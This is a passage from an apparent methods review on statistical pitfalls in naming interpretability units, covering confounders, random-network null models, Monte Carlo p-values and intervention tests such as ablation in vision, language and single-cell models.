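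Single words can also explain associations with more abstract concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined units that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Reasoning texts often contain words such as "wait" and "but", so the researchers inserted a few of each unit's most activating words or phrases into non-reasoning texts. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this activated 45% to 90% of the candidate units. They classified each unit by its strongest response to several insertion methods, which makes a positive result easier to obtain. For the remaining units, however, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not. No unit met all the criteria for representing reasoning.

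Ma and colleagues also explain why a sparse autoencoder might favour such words. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue of size a in one direction and a variable part of size b spread over 100 others, all perpendicular. In the simplest case, a sparsity penalty λ subtracts λ/2 from the size of every coordinate and sets anything smaller to zero. If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The coordinates of the variable part are typically about 0.1, so most become zero, and their theorem shows that on average no more than 5.4% of that part's squared size remains. If reasoning takes many forms but usually comes with the same few words, a single unit is more likely to capture the words than the reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplified model of an autoencoder with ideal directions, so it shows only a possible cause of their results.

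### Hospitals, scanners and gene expression

In medical images, the confounder is often where the data came from. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical techniques and laboratory protocols as sources of differences between hospitals. If one hospital supplies most of the images of a certain cancer, a unit that responds to that hospital's stain will be associated with the cancer.

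Models for tissue images contain a great deal of information about which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared how strongly cancer type and hospital influenced the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in a model's latent space. Cancer type had the greater influence in only one model, Virchow2. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), that evaluation covered ten public models, and the hospital could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of them.

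To find the units that carry information about the scanner, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (*EXPOSE*, 2026) used 8,141 pairs of aligned images of the same prostate tissue from two scanners. Since both images in a pair show the same tissue, a difference in a unit's activation cannot come from the patient's biology. They trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from 3,840 sparse-autoencoder units and ranked the units by their weights. The units with large weights mostly had small weights in a second classifier that predicted whether the cancer would return, so information about the scanner was partly separate from information about recurrence.

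The separation was incomplete, because many scanner-related units were most active on the same tissue regions in both scans. Removing units also helped only a little. When Witte and colleagues masked 3,500 of the 3,840 units, the average area under the ROC curve for predicting relapse rose from 0.609 to 0.622 on four kinds of tissue preparation absent from training. A simpler way to use such pairs for naming would be to count those in which a unit is active on only one of the two images. If that image nearly always comes from the same scanner, the unit is responding at least partly to the scanner.

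In gene data, overall expression level can be the confounder. If a unit's top genes are the most active genes in the cell, they will match any pathway that consists mainly of very active genes. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, found a similar effect in links between genes rather than in units. He scored pairs of genes by a model's attention, which controls how much the representation of one gene draws on that of another, and compared the scores with known regulatory links. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.66 to 0.54 after he removed what the genes' expression statistics could predict, a loss of about 76% of the signal above chance. For ordinary correlations between genes, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

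He then tested which genes respond when another gene is suppressed. He matched each gene that responded with five of similar expression that did not. Attention still separated the two groups somewhat, with an area under the curve of 0.609, but added nothing to a prediction from expression statistics. An analyst could match genes in the same way before testing whether a unit's top 20 genes are enriched for a pathway.

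Pooling can also hide associations that exist only in some strata. Kendiukhov scored gene links separately within groups of similar cells and kept each link's highest score, which improved recovery of known links by up to 85%. Taking the highest of several scores could have produced false links, but he found no increase in false positives when he divided the cells at random.

### Class labels in the CUB bird data

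When the labels describe classes, the class can be the confounder. A concept bottleneck model predicts scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak", and is supposed to predict the class from those scores. Because the scores already have names, a good match should be easy to interpret. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this expectation on the standard data set for such models, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

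The usual version of the data labels 112 concepts by majority vote within each species, so every image of a species has the same labels, even if the bird's beak is hidden. These class-level labels agree with the annotations of individual images only about 82% of the time, or 84% when the annotator was certain. A model that predicted what each image showed would therefore score about 82% on those labels. The two standard models in the audit scored about 95%, which Saralajew and colleagues say is possible only by using cues to the species.

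The audit measured the class information in the concept scores by training a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone. Its accuracy was 72% when the network producing the scores could use the whole image, and 43% when each score could depend only on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. The best classifier given the annotators' labels for each image reached 37.5%. Training the patch-based model to predict species as well as concepts raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Because the annotations are noisy and incomplete, 37.5% is not a strict limit on the accuracy possible from scores that reflect only the concepts. The audit also acknowledges that changing the network may have changed more than the area it could see, but the drop from 72% to 43% is large.

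Even the patch-based scores often used the wrong part of the bird. With class-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head identifies the species well, so a model can use it to predict the colour of a wing.

Class information can make a match look perfect even when the unit does not detect the concept. Suppose ten of the 200 species have curved beaks, and each of ten units detects a different one of these species by its head plumage, not its beak. With class-level labels, each unit has a precision of 100% for "curved beak", and the ten units scored as a group also have a recall of 100%.

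Stratifying by species cannot reveal the mistake, because the class-level labels never vary within a species. Every shuffle within the strata gives the same overlap, so the p-value is 1 for every unit, even one that does detect beaks. The analyst needs labels for individual images, which vary within a species. Some of this variation is useful because it reflects whether the beak is hidden, but some comes from annotation errors, since each image was labeled by only one person, who sometimes made mistakes.

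### Limits of adjustment

Stratification works only for measured confounders, but even if nobody has labelled water, the analyst can work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the association. Suppose a yes-or-no variable fully explains it, so that the unit is unrelated to the concept within each stratum. The ratio of the variable's frequency among items with the concept to its frequency among other items must then be at least as large as the same ratio for the unit's activation. In the pooled table, the unit is active on 73% of duck images and 16% of the others, a ratio of 4.5. Water appears in 80% of duck images and 13% of the others, a ratio of 6, so it is a possible explanation. A background feature that is only twice as common in duck images cannot be the sole cause.

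Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect that a concept is missing. Their example is a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and expects that moving closer to the North Pole always means moving away from the South Pole. Going deeper underground brings both poles closer, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth. Their method looks for a unit whose relations to two known concepts contradict the relation between those concepts. In simulations, it distinguished a round world from a flat one when it gave more weight to directions that affected the model's prediction, but not when it weighted all directions equally. However, many confounders cause no such contradiction. For example, a water unit would be positively related to ducks and boats, which would also be positively related to each other, so the method would find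 no contradiction.

Measured confounders can also be hard to adjust for. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 strata, more than the number of images in the duck example. A stratum contributes nothing if it has only one image, if the concept is always present or if the unit is always active. Fewer, broader strata leave some of the confounding in place. Suppose 100 of the 200 water images show open water, with the unit active on 95 and ducks on 60. The other 100 show only a little water, with the unit active on 50 and ducks on 20. If unit and duck are independent within each group, the expected overlaps are 57 and 10. Pooling all 200 images into one "water" stratum would then give an odds ratio of 2.8.

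The amount of water is really a continuous variable, and Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no generally valid test can work when the confounder is continuous. A test that keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% for every distribution in which two variables are independent given such a confounder detects any real association at most 5% of the time. This is because hardly any two items have exactly the same value of the confounder, so the unit and the concept might both depend on it in fine detail that the data cannot reveal. The result also applies when the unit and the concept are yes-or-no variables, but not when the confounder takes only a few values, because the analyst can then test the items at each value separately.

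A useful test has to make assumptions about how the confounder affects the unit and the concept. Shah and Peters suggest using separate regressions to predict the unit's activation and the concept from the confounder. The analyst multiplies the two prediction errors for each item, then divides the average product by its standard error. If the unit and concept are independent given the confounder, and both regressions are accurate enough, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test can miss associations in which the errors are related but uncorrelated, but this matters little for naming, where only a positive association counts.

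An analyst can also adjust for too much. Suppose a flat bill is visible in 80 of 100 duck images and in no other image, and a unit is active on 72 of those 80. The unit is also active on 1 of the other 20 duck images and 45 of the 900 images without ducks. Its precision for "duck" is 62%, its recall is 73% and its odds ratio is 51. If the analyst stratifies by whether a flat bill is visible, the stratum with visible bills contains only ducks, so it contributes nothing to the adjusted odds ratio. The other stratum has an odds ratio of 1, so the adjusted odds ratio is also 1, as it was for the water unit.

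The analyst must decide which variables belong to the concept before choosing the strata, because the calculation cannot show which adjustment was right. A flat bill is part of what makes a bird look like a duck, whereas water is only where ducks are often found. The decision is harder when the variable is bird species, because a curved beak helps define a species. Stratifying by species therefore removes much of the real evidence for a beak unit along with the confounding.

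### When the correlation changes

A confounded name can be useful as long as the correlation stays the same. In the original 1,000 images, the unit named "duck" is active on 73% of the duck images. Suppose a user applies it to 1,000 farm photographs. Again, 200 show water and 100 show ducks, but all the ducks are on land. The unit is still active on 90% of the water images and 5% of the rest, or 220 images in total, so the user can't detect the change from the number of activations. Only five of the 220 images show a duck, so recall falls to 5%. The odds ratio falls to 0.17, which means that activation is now evidence against a duck.

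*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) measured a similar effect in models that classify whole slides of tissue. Accuracy fell substantially for most combinations of models as the correlation between hospital and diagnosis increased. On breast cancer slides, two models trained on both images and text still performed well when the correlation was strong. A name learned from one hospital's data therefore needs testing on data in which hospital and diagnosis have a different relationship, and adding patients from the same hospital is not enough. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious feature is simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

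Confounded names also make it harder to correct a model. If the score for "curved beak" follows the species, the model learns to use it as evidence of species. Someone who changes the score after looking at the beak then changes that evidence, when they meant only to correct the beak's shape. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part named by each concept, though they did not test such corrections directly. In one of the standard models, blurring lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user who checked the concept scores would have found almost no sign of why the prediction had changed.

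## Names that appear in untrained networks

A unit's name may not reflect anything the network learned, even when no confounder explains the name. A network with random weights still computes functions of its input, and some of its units will correlate with concepts in that input. Fisher's test correctly detects these associations, so it can name units in an untrained network.

### Why random units follow concepts

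A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same every time the token occurs. Suppose all the weights, including the embeddings, are random, and each unit in an early layer is active on a random tenth of the vocabulary. About one unit in ten will then be active every time "duck" occurs. If "duck" occurs 50 times in 10,000 tokens, and such a unit is active on 1,000 tokens, the overlap is 50, compared with an expected 5, and the p-value is about 10⁻⁵⁰. In a layer of 1,000 units, about 100 would pass any realistic correction for multiple comparisons.

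Held-out text would confirm all of these names, because the weights are fixed and the same units will be active on "duck" in any other text. Chance affects only the choice of weights, so another random network would also have about 100 duck units, but different ones.

These units have only 5% precision, so a minimum precision threshold would exclude them. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the random network could have a unit that activates only on "duck", with perfect precision and recall.

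Concepts that cover many words are harder to match by chance. Suppose "water bird" covers 20 words that each occur ten times in the same text. About 4% of the random units will be active on at least five of these words. Each of these units overlaps the concept on at least 50 tokens instead of the expected 20, which gives a p-value below 10⁻⁸, but its recall may be only 25%. The probability that a random unit is active on at least 15 of the 20 words is about one in 100 billion.

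Random weights can also make a unit in an image network respond more to blue than to green, which is enough to associate the unit with water.

### Choosing a null model

To find out whether a name depends on training, the analyst can repeat the naming procedure on a null model, which is a version of the network or data that lacks the property in question. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list several null models and point out that they answer different questions. Applied to naming, these are:

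| What the analyst changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles the labels | Activations, number of items with the concept | Is there an association? |
| Randomizes all the weights | Architecture, inputs, labels | Did training create it? |
| Randomizes one block of layers | The other trained layers | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| Rotates the activations at random | All the information in the layer | Is it special to individual units? |
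| Uses a partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, earlier training | Did it appear later in training? |

Fisher's test covers the first row, since it gives the exact result of all possible shuffles, but it doesn't address the other four questions. The random duck units would easily pass the first comparison but fail the second.

Rotation tests whether concepts line up with single units or only with mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues used it this way in Network Dissection and found that far fewer concepts had a matching unit afterwards. Rotation is useless for some other methods. A linear classifier that uses all the units can reverse the rotation by adjusting its weights. A sparse autoencoder retrained on the rotated activations can learn exactly the same units, because rotation changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity. The analyst should instead keep the autoencoder fixed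 or compare its units with random directions.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of training, can show when a match appeared. But checkpoints from one training run are not independent of one another, so they do not provide a p-value by themselves.

### A p-value for the number of named units

With B random networks, the analyst can calculate a Monte Carlo p-value, which estimates by repeated random draws what would be hard to calculate exactly:

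p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one)/(B + 1).

The result can be any score, including the number of units named. Suppose an analyst names 430 of a trained network's 1,000 units with an F1 of at least 0.5. The analyst then repeats the same procedure, including every search and correction, on 19 random networks and names between 150 and 310 units in each. None of the 19 reaches 430, so the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. If one of them had 450 named units, the p-value would be 2/20 = 0.10.

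The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one more draw from the same distribution, and its chance of ranking first out of 20 would be 1 in 20. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) likewise shows that, for shuffles, the formula becomes a simple proportion when the original data count as one of the draws.

Some software leaves out the 1 that should be added to the numerator and denominator of a permutation p-value, and can therefore return zero. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), report that this understates most published permutation p-values by about one divided by the number of permutations. They are most concerned about zeros that go into a correction for multiple comparisons. If an analyst compared the trained network's best F1 for each of 50 concepts with the best F1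 in each of the 19 random networks, and training made no difference, the trained network would still beat all 19 for 2.5 concepts on average. Without the 1, these concepts would have p-values of zero and pass any correction. With it, no p-value can be below 0.05, and passing a Bonferroni correction for 50 concepts requires at least 999 random networks.

Testing the total number of named units takes far fewer networks, but it does not show which of the 430 names depend on training. If the total included every unit with a significant p-value, random networks would score very high, because all their duck units with a precision of 5% would count.

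### The salmon and the randomized BERT

The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a brain scan of a dead fish. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which the scan is divided. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, where chance alone would give about eight significant voxels, they found 16. Some formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxel was significant, even at a level of 25%.

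The salmon study was aimed at the common practice of not correcting for multiple comparisons. According to its journal version, about a quarter of the relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 reported no such correction. Correction also does not solve the separate problem of circular analysis, according to the same paper.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated something similar with BERT. They randomized all its weights, ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged each review's token representations. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted this better than chance on held-out reviews. They note that correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to fix the error in the salmon study, but argue that interpretability research has more fundamental problems.

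Correcting for multiple comparisons may not eliminate the names found in a random network. A random BERT's average representation of a review still depends on the words in the review, and words such as "awful" are more common in negative reviews. This association is real, so it will survive any correction if there are enough reviews. In the dead salmon fMRI study, by contrast, the salmon's brain had no information about the photographs it was shown.

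The paper's appendix therefore compares trained networks with random ones, using the Monte Carlo p-value. In the first experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer of the trained BERT to predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, and did the same for 100 random versions. Every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks at the 5% level, which required that at most four of the 100 matched or beat it. The advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might detect an effect of training.

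In the second experiment, classifiers predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. The effect seemed large compared with always guessing the most common tag, but it was much smaller compared with random networks, and only the middle layers were significantly better. Training clearly helped in the third experiment, which predicted the coordinates of places from the representations in Pythia 160M. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

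All three experiments show how much the baseline matters, but their predictions used many units at once, so they do not test the names of single units.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested descriptions of single units. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network used in these and most other language models.) For each size, they compared five versions:

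| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Before training | Original random start | Original random start |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random |
| Partly randomized | Trained | Random |
| Control | New random noise at every token | Trained |

They sampled 100 units from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each unit from texts that activated it. The model then read other texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens fitted the description. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

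For the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In smaller models, such as the one with 70 million parameters, the random networks scored somewhat lower than the trained one. Training the autoencoders on more data did not change the overall pattern in the models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

The control network's weights were trained, but a word such as "duck" had a different embedding each time it occurred, so no unit could respond consistently to the word. The random networks had consistent embeddings, and this seems to have been enough for good descriptions. One unit in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was most active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about coaches at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. In a partly randomized network, a unit responded to the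 letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each unit's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained network the spread grew in later layers, while in the random networks most units still responded to only one or a few tokens. Units in the random networks that did respond to many tokens usually had poor descriptions, and only the trained network had units that responded to many tokens and were described accurately. The average score did not show this difference, because a description such as "the word 'papers'" can score as well as a description of an abstract idea.

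An analyst can look for the same difference by stratifying by token. In the first example, a random unit is active on every "duck" or on none, so its association with birds would vanish if the analyst compared only occurrences of the same word. A unit that responds to meaning should be more active on "duck" the bird than on "duck" the verb.

#### How random layers preserve structure

Suppose an input is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz + noise, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = WDz + W × noise. This leaves z unchanged and changes the feature directions from the columns of D to those of WD. A sparse autoencoder may therefore still be able to recover the features after the random layer.

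Real layers are not purely linear. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, random two-layer networks produced outputs that a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct with few active units, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

#### When random networks fail to match

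Whether units in a random network match a concept depends on the concept. *InterPLM* (2024) matched sparse-autoencoder units in protein language models to annotations from Swiss-Prot, a protein database. With a trained model, it found up to 2,548 units per layer that matched a concept. With a randomized model, it found units for individual amino acids, which are the model's input tokens, but none for the more complex biological concepts it tested. A name such as "glycine" is therefore weak evidence of learning, and a name for a complex structure is much stronger evidence.

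In chess, too, sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, according to earlier work that Heap and colleagues mention. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data. In language, rare features of the input are often meaningful in themselves, because many words are rare.

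#### Random autoencoders on a trained network

Units can also match concepts when the network is fully trained but the autoencoder's training is restricted. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested three such restrictions on a trained language model. One version fixed the encoder at random weights, another fixed the decoder, and a third let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for description quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when a few units had to predict a concept.

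These baselines are only partly random, because the rest of each autoencoder could still learn. In the third version, each direction needed a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This still allows a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the start, so a direction can move quite far towards a real feature. The version with a fixed encoder is the most relevant to naming, since the encoder largely determines when a unit is active.

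Méloux and colleagues argue that null models need not take much compute, which is true of rotations and shuffled labels. But each random network needs its own sparse autoencoder, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours to train each autoencoder on one graphics processor. At that rate, 19 random networks would take about 228 hours for a single layer, and 999 would take more than a year.

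### What a match in a random network means

A name can be accurate even if a random network also produces a match. The "trainers" unit was most active on that word, and Heap and colleagues accept that a sparse autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple computation a random network performs. The match matters if the name is used as evidence that the network learned the concept, but is irrelevant if the name only means that the unit is active when the word occurs.

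A unit that does no better than a random network may still be important, because a trained network may use information that a random one would have preserved. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding from their second experiment that the other layers of BERT lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already available in the token embeddings. Later layers could still depend on that information.

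Scoring higher than random networks also doesn't show that a name is correct. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a very low bar. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the unit that responds to water had an F1 of 0.46 for "duck". If no unit in 99 random networks reached 0.46, the Monte Carlo p-value would be 0.01, even though "duck" is the wrong name.

To test whether later layers have built a concept from individual words, the analyst can keep the trained embeddings and randomize only those layers. The choice of random weights also affects the comparison. When Heap and colleagues gave random weights the same mean and variance as the trained weights, the resulting networks resembled the trained network on several measures more than the network at its original random initialization did. A name that holds up against the original initialization might therefore fail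 against the matched random weights, even though neither network's later layers have learned anything about the concept.

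## Testing a name by intervention

Most of the tests so far compare activations and labels as the analyst finds them. In an intervention, the analyst changes one thing and measures the effect on another.

One way to test a name is to edit the input. If a unit is named "duck", the analyst can remove the duck from a photograph of a pond and check whether the unit becomes inactive. This tests whether the unit responds to ducks or to something that usually accompanies them. Ji and colleagues did this with generated images, and Ma and colleagues did it with inserted words.

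The analyst can instead edit the unit and leave the photograph unchanged. The analyst sets the unit's activation to zero (ablation) or raises it (steering). The later layers then use the altered value, and the analyst compares the network's output with its usual output. This tests whether the network uses the unit, and for what.

Editing the input and ablating the unit cannot replace each other as tests. Removing the ducks from the input would leave the earlier water unit active, so the name "duck" would fail. But if a classifier treats water as evidence of ducks, ablating the unit would lower the classifier's duck score and seem to confirm the wrong name. Conversely, a unit may track ducks perfectly while no later layer uses it, in which case ablating it changes nothing.

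### Photographs that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues tested names by editing images. They first matched units to concepts by F1 on labelled photographs, using either the best single unit or a group of up to three. To build a group, they chose the unit that best matched the concept, set aside the images it covered, and looked for the unit that best matched the rest. They stopped when adding another unit no longer raised the group's F1. Groups consistently matched concepts better than single units did.

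They then used an image generator to make pairs of photographs. In 2,933 pairs, the generator changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and kept its pose and background. In another 2,534 pairs, it removed every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene. They did not add objects to these scenes, because the results would often have looked unrealistic.

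A group counts as active if any of its units is active. For each pair, the change is 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 otherwise. Write Δ₁ for the average change in groups matched to the attribute that the edit added, and Δ₂ for the average change in groups matched to the attribute it removed. The score is then

TAPAScore = Δ₁ − Δ₂.

Suppose a spotted breast replaces a plain one in 100 pairs. The "spotted" group switches on in 60 pairs and off in five, so Δ₁ = 0.55. The "plain" group switches on in ten pairs and off in 40, so Δ₂ = −0.30. The score is 0.85 out of a possible 2. Switches in random directions cancel out on average, which helps explain why untrained autoencoders scored close to zero even though some of their units had matched concepts by chance.

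Fisher's test does not suit such data because the two images in a pair are related. McNemar's exact test uses only the pairs in which the group changed. If an edit were equally likely to switch the "spotted" group on or off, the probability that at least 60 of 65 changes would be in the expected direction is about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

A good match did not always mean a good response. Klotz and colleagues trained four autoencoder designs, with 128 to 4,096 units, on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. With CLIP and the bird photographs, autoencoders with better matches generally had higher TAPAScores. But for the TopK design, matching improved up to 2,048 units while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. For everyday scenes, the correlation between the two scores was near zero for groups and negative for single units, so choosing an autoencoder by its single units' F1 would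 have favoured those whose units responded less well. The decline in TAPAScore in large autoencoders was usually milder with DINOv2.

Larger autoencoders have more candidate units for each concept, so the best match may more often be a unit that responds to the concept's usual surroundings rather than the concept itself. In one autoencoder with 2,048 units, the four images that most activated the "sports ball" unit were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. If the generator removed the ball from a tennis photograph, a tennis unit would probably stay active, so it would add nothing to the score. However, a unit that is active only when both a ball and a tennis court are present would pass this test, even though it would miss a ball on a beach.

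The groups also responded to edits of attributes they were not named for. An edit switched on or off an average of 21% of the groups matched to attributes it should have left alone in the bird photographs, and 12% in the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, and the switches do not inflate the TAPAScore if those in the two directions balance. Shared units may explain some of the switching, since a single unit for yellow can belong to the groups for yellow heads, crowns and throats.

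Faulty edits may explain some of the rest. A unit may respond to the wrong attribute if an edit changes two, and a correctly named unit will seem to fail if the edit changes neither. The researchers used a classifier to flag suspicious pairs, which they then checked by eye. To test the flags, they reviewed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs of each kind without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged bird pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones (Fisher's test, p = 0.025), so about a tenth of the unflagged bird pairs are probably faulty (95% interval 6% to 17%). For everyday scenes, the rejection rates were 41.3% and 32.7% (p = 0.15), and the researchers inspected every pair they kept.

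### Names for 107,000 units in two cell models

Kendiukhov combined Fisher's test with both kinds of intervention. He studied Geneformer and scGPT, two networks each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million individual cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the activity values. He trained a TopK autoencoder with K = 32 on every layer.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
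|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Units per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Cells | 2,000 from K562, a leukaemia cell line | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
| Working units | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Units with at least one name | 43,241 (52.4%) | 7,595 (31.0%) |

The names came from Fisher's tests on each unit's top 20 genes. The Geneformer units received 336,067 names, nearly eight per named unit. Because the cells and the autoencoders also differed, the gap between 52.4% and 31.0% does not show that Geneformer is easier to interpret.

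Kendiukhov does not state the background set or which tests the Benjamini–Hochberg correction covered, either in the passage on annotation or in the supplement. The analysis code is public, so readers can check both. If the background included genes that could never have reached the top 20, many of the p-values would be too small.

The choice of test family has less effect on the overall result. Even if he corrected each unit separately, at most about 4,100 meaningless units would get a name on average, far fewer than 43,241. Neither choice of family would account for correlations between genes, which can produce plausible names for random directions. Neither the article nor the supplement reports how many units would get a name from random gene sets, random directions or an untrained network. Without such a control, nobody can tell how much of the 52.4% depends on what Geneformer learned.

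Some evidence suggests that the procedure discriminates between units. Only 27 of the 189 Geneformer units that lay close to a main axis of variation got a name (14.3%), against 52.5% of the others. In another cell model, AIDO.Cell, *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* found significant Gene Ontology names for about 64% of autoencoder units and 34% of the raw activations. Autoencoders evidently help, but 34% is high for raw activations, which often mix several concepts. It also doesn't measure how often units get names by chance, because the network had learned the raw activations too.

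Kendiukhov separately tested units for associations with 56 cell types. At layer 7 of scGPT, 2,028 of 2,048 units (99.0%) were enriched for at least one type, so we learn little about a unit from knowing that it passed. The article reports using mean activations and Fisher's test but does not explain how the averages were converted into counts. Cells from one tissue also share laboratory handling, so a unit that responds to handling could be enriched for several cell types from that tissue. Such units may exist, since *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found technical as well as biological signals in Geneformer, scGPT and a third model.

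### Ablating the named units

To find out whether Geneformer uses its named units, Kendiukhov ablated 50 units at layer 11, one at a time, in 200 cells. He let the remaining layers run and measured the change in the network's output scores at each gene's position. For each unit, he calculated

specificity = |average change at annotated genes| / |average change at other genes|,

where the annotated genes are those in the gene set that gave the unit its name. The median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 units exceeded 2. In scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no unit exceeded 2. But the scGPT experiment set every gene's activity to 1.0, because he had not kept the original values. It therefore says little about how scGPT processes real cells.

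The Geneformer result is weaker evidence for the names than it seems, because the test partly reuses the evidence that produced them. A unit gets its name from the genes that activate it most, and ablating it has a direct effect only at positions where it is active. Consider a hypothetical cell with 2,000 genes, 100 of them in a pathway. A unit is active on 20 genes, five of which are in the pathway, and ablating it changes the output by 1 at those 20 positions and nowhere else. The average change is 5/100 for pathway genes and 15/1,900 for the others, a ratio of 6.3. This ratio comes entirely from the counts in Fisher's table. A fairer test would compare pathway genes with other genes that activate the unit equally strongly.

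The largest ratios also have tiny denominators. The highest, 114.5, belongs to a unit named after the negative regulation of cell differentiation. Ablating it changed the scores by an average of −0.208 at annotated genes and +0.002 at the others. Because the formula averages the changes before taking the absolute value, large increases and decreases at the other genes could cancel out and leave a small denominator.

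Cancellation also affects the comparison across units. The mean change over all 50 units was −0.116 at annotated genes and −0.005 at others, which Kendiukhov presents as a 23-fold difference. One unit, named after the mitotic spindle, had a change of −2.799 at annotated genes and −0.367 at others. It accounts for almost half of the total change at annotated genes. At other genes, its negative change is larger in size than the total for all 50 units, so the remaining 49 must have had a positive total that partly cancelled it.

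Finally, he chose the 50 units for their rich annotations, so the median does not describe named units in general, or unnamed ones. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, addressed this selection by ablating all 4,065 units at layer 5 that were active often enough and counting how many units in three later layers each ablation affected. Of the 20 units with the most effects, eight had no name, which he attributes to a bias in studies that select annotated units. But the other 12 make up 60% of the 20, close to the 53.8% of all tested units that had names, so an analyst can infer little about a unit's importance from whether it has a name.

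The counts of affected units need to be compared with chance. He used 20 cells per unit and required a standardized effect above 0.5 with a mostly consistent direction. If he standardized the effect by its variation between cells, changes in random directions would exceed 0.5 almost 4% of the time before the consistency rule was applied. The average ablation affected 343 units, or about 2.5% of those in the three layers.

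### Overlap between ablation and co-activation

In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested whether units that affect one another also have related names. He ablated 30 well-annotated Geneformer units in each of four layers. Of the resulting links between named units, 52.9% joined units that shared at least one annotation. He considers this far above chance but gives no chance rate for these pairs. That rate could be high, since some linked units shared more than 100 annotations. Shuffling the pairs would show how often two richly annotated units share an annotation by chance.

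The study also compares the units affected by ablation with those found by co-activation, meaning that they are active together with units in the earlier layer more often than expected. The overlap was above 90%, which Kendiukhov takes as validation of both methods. But co-activation had already picked out more than 89% of all the working units:

| Layers | Share of affected units found by co-activation | Share of all working units found by co-activation |
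|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

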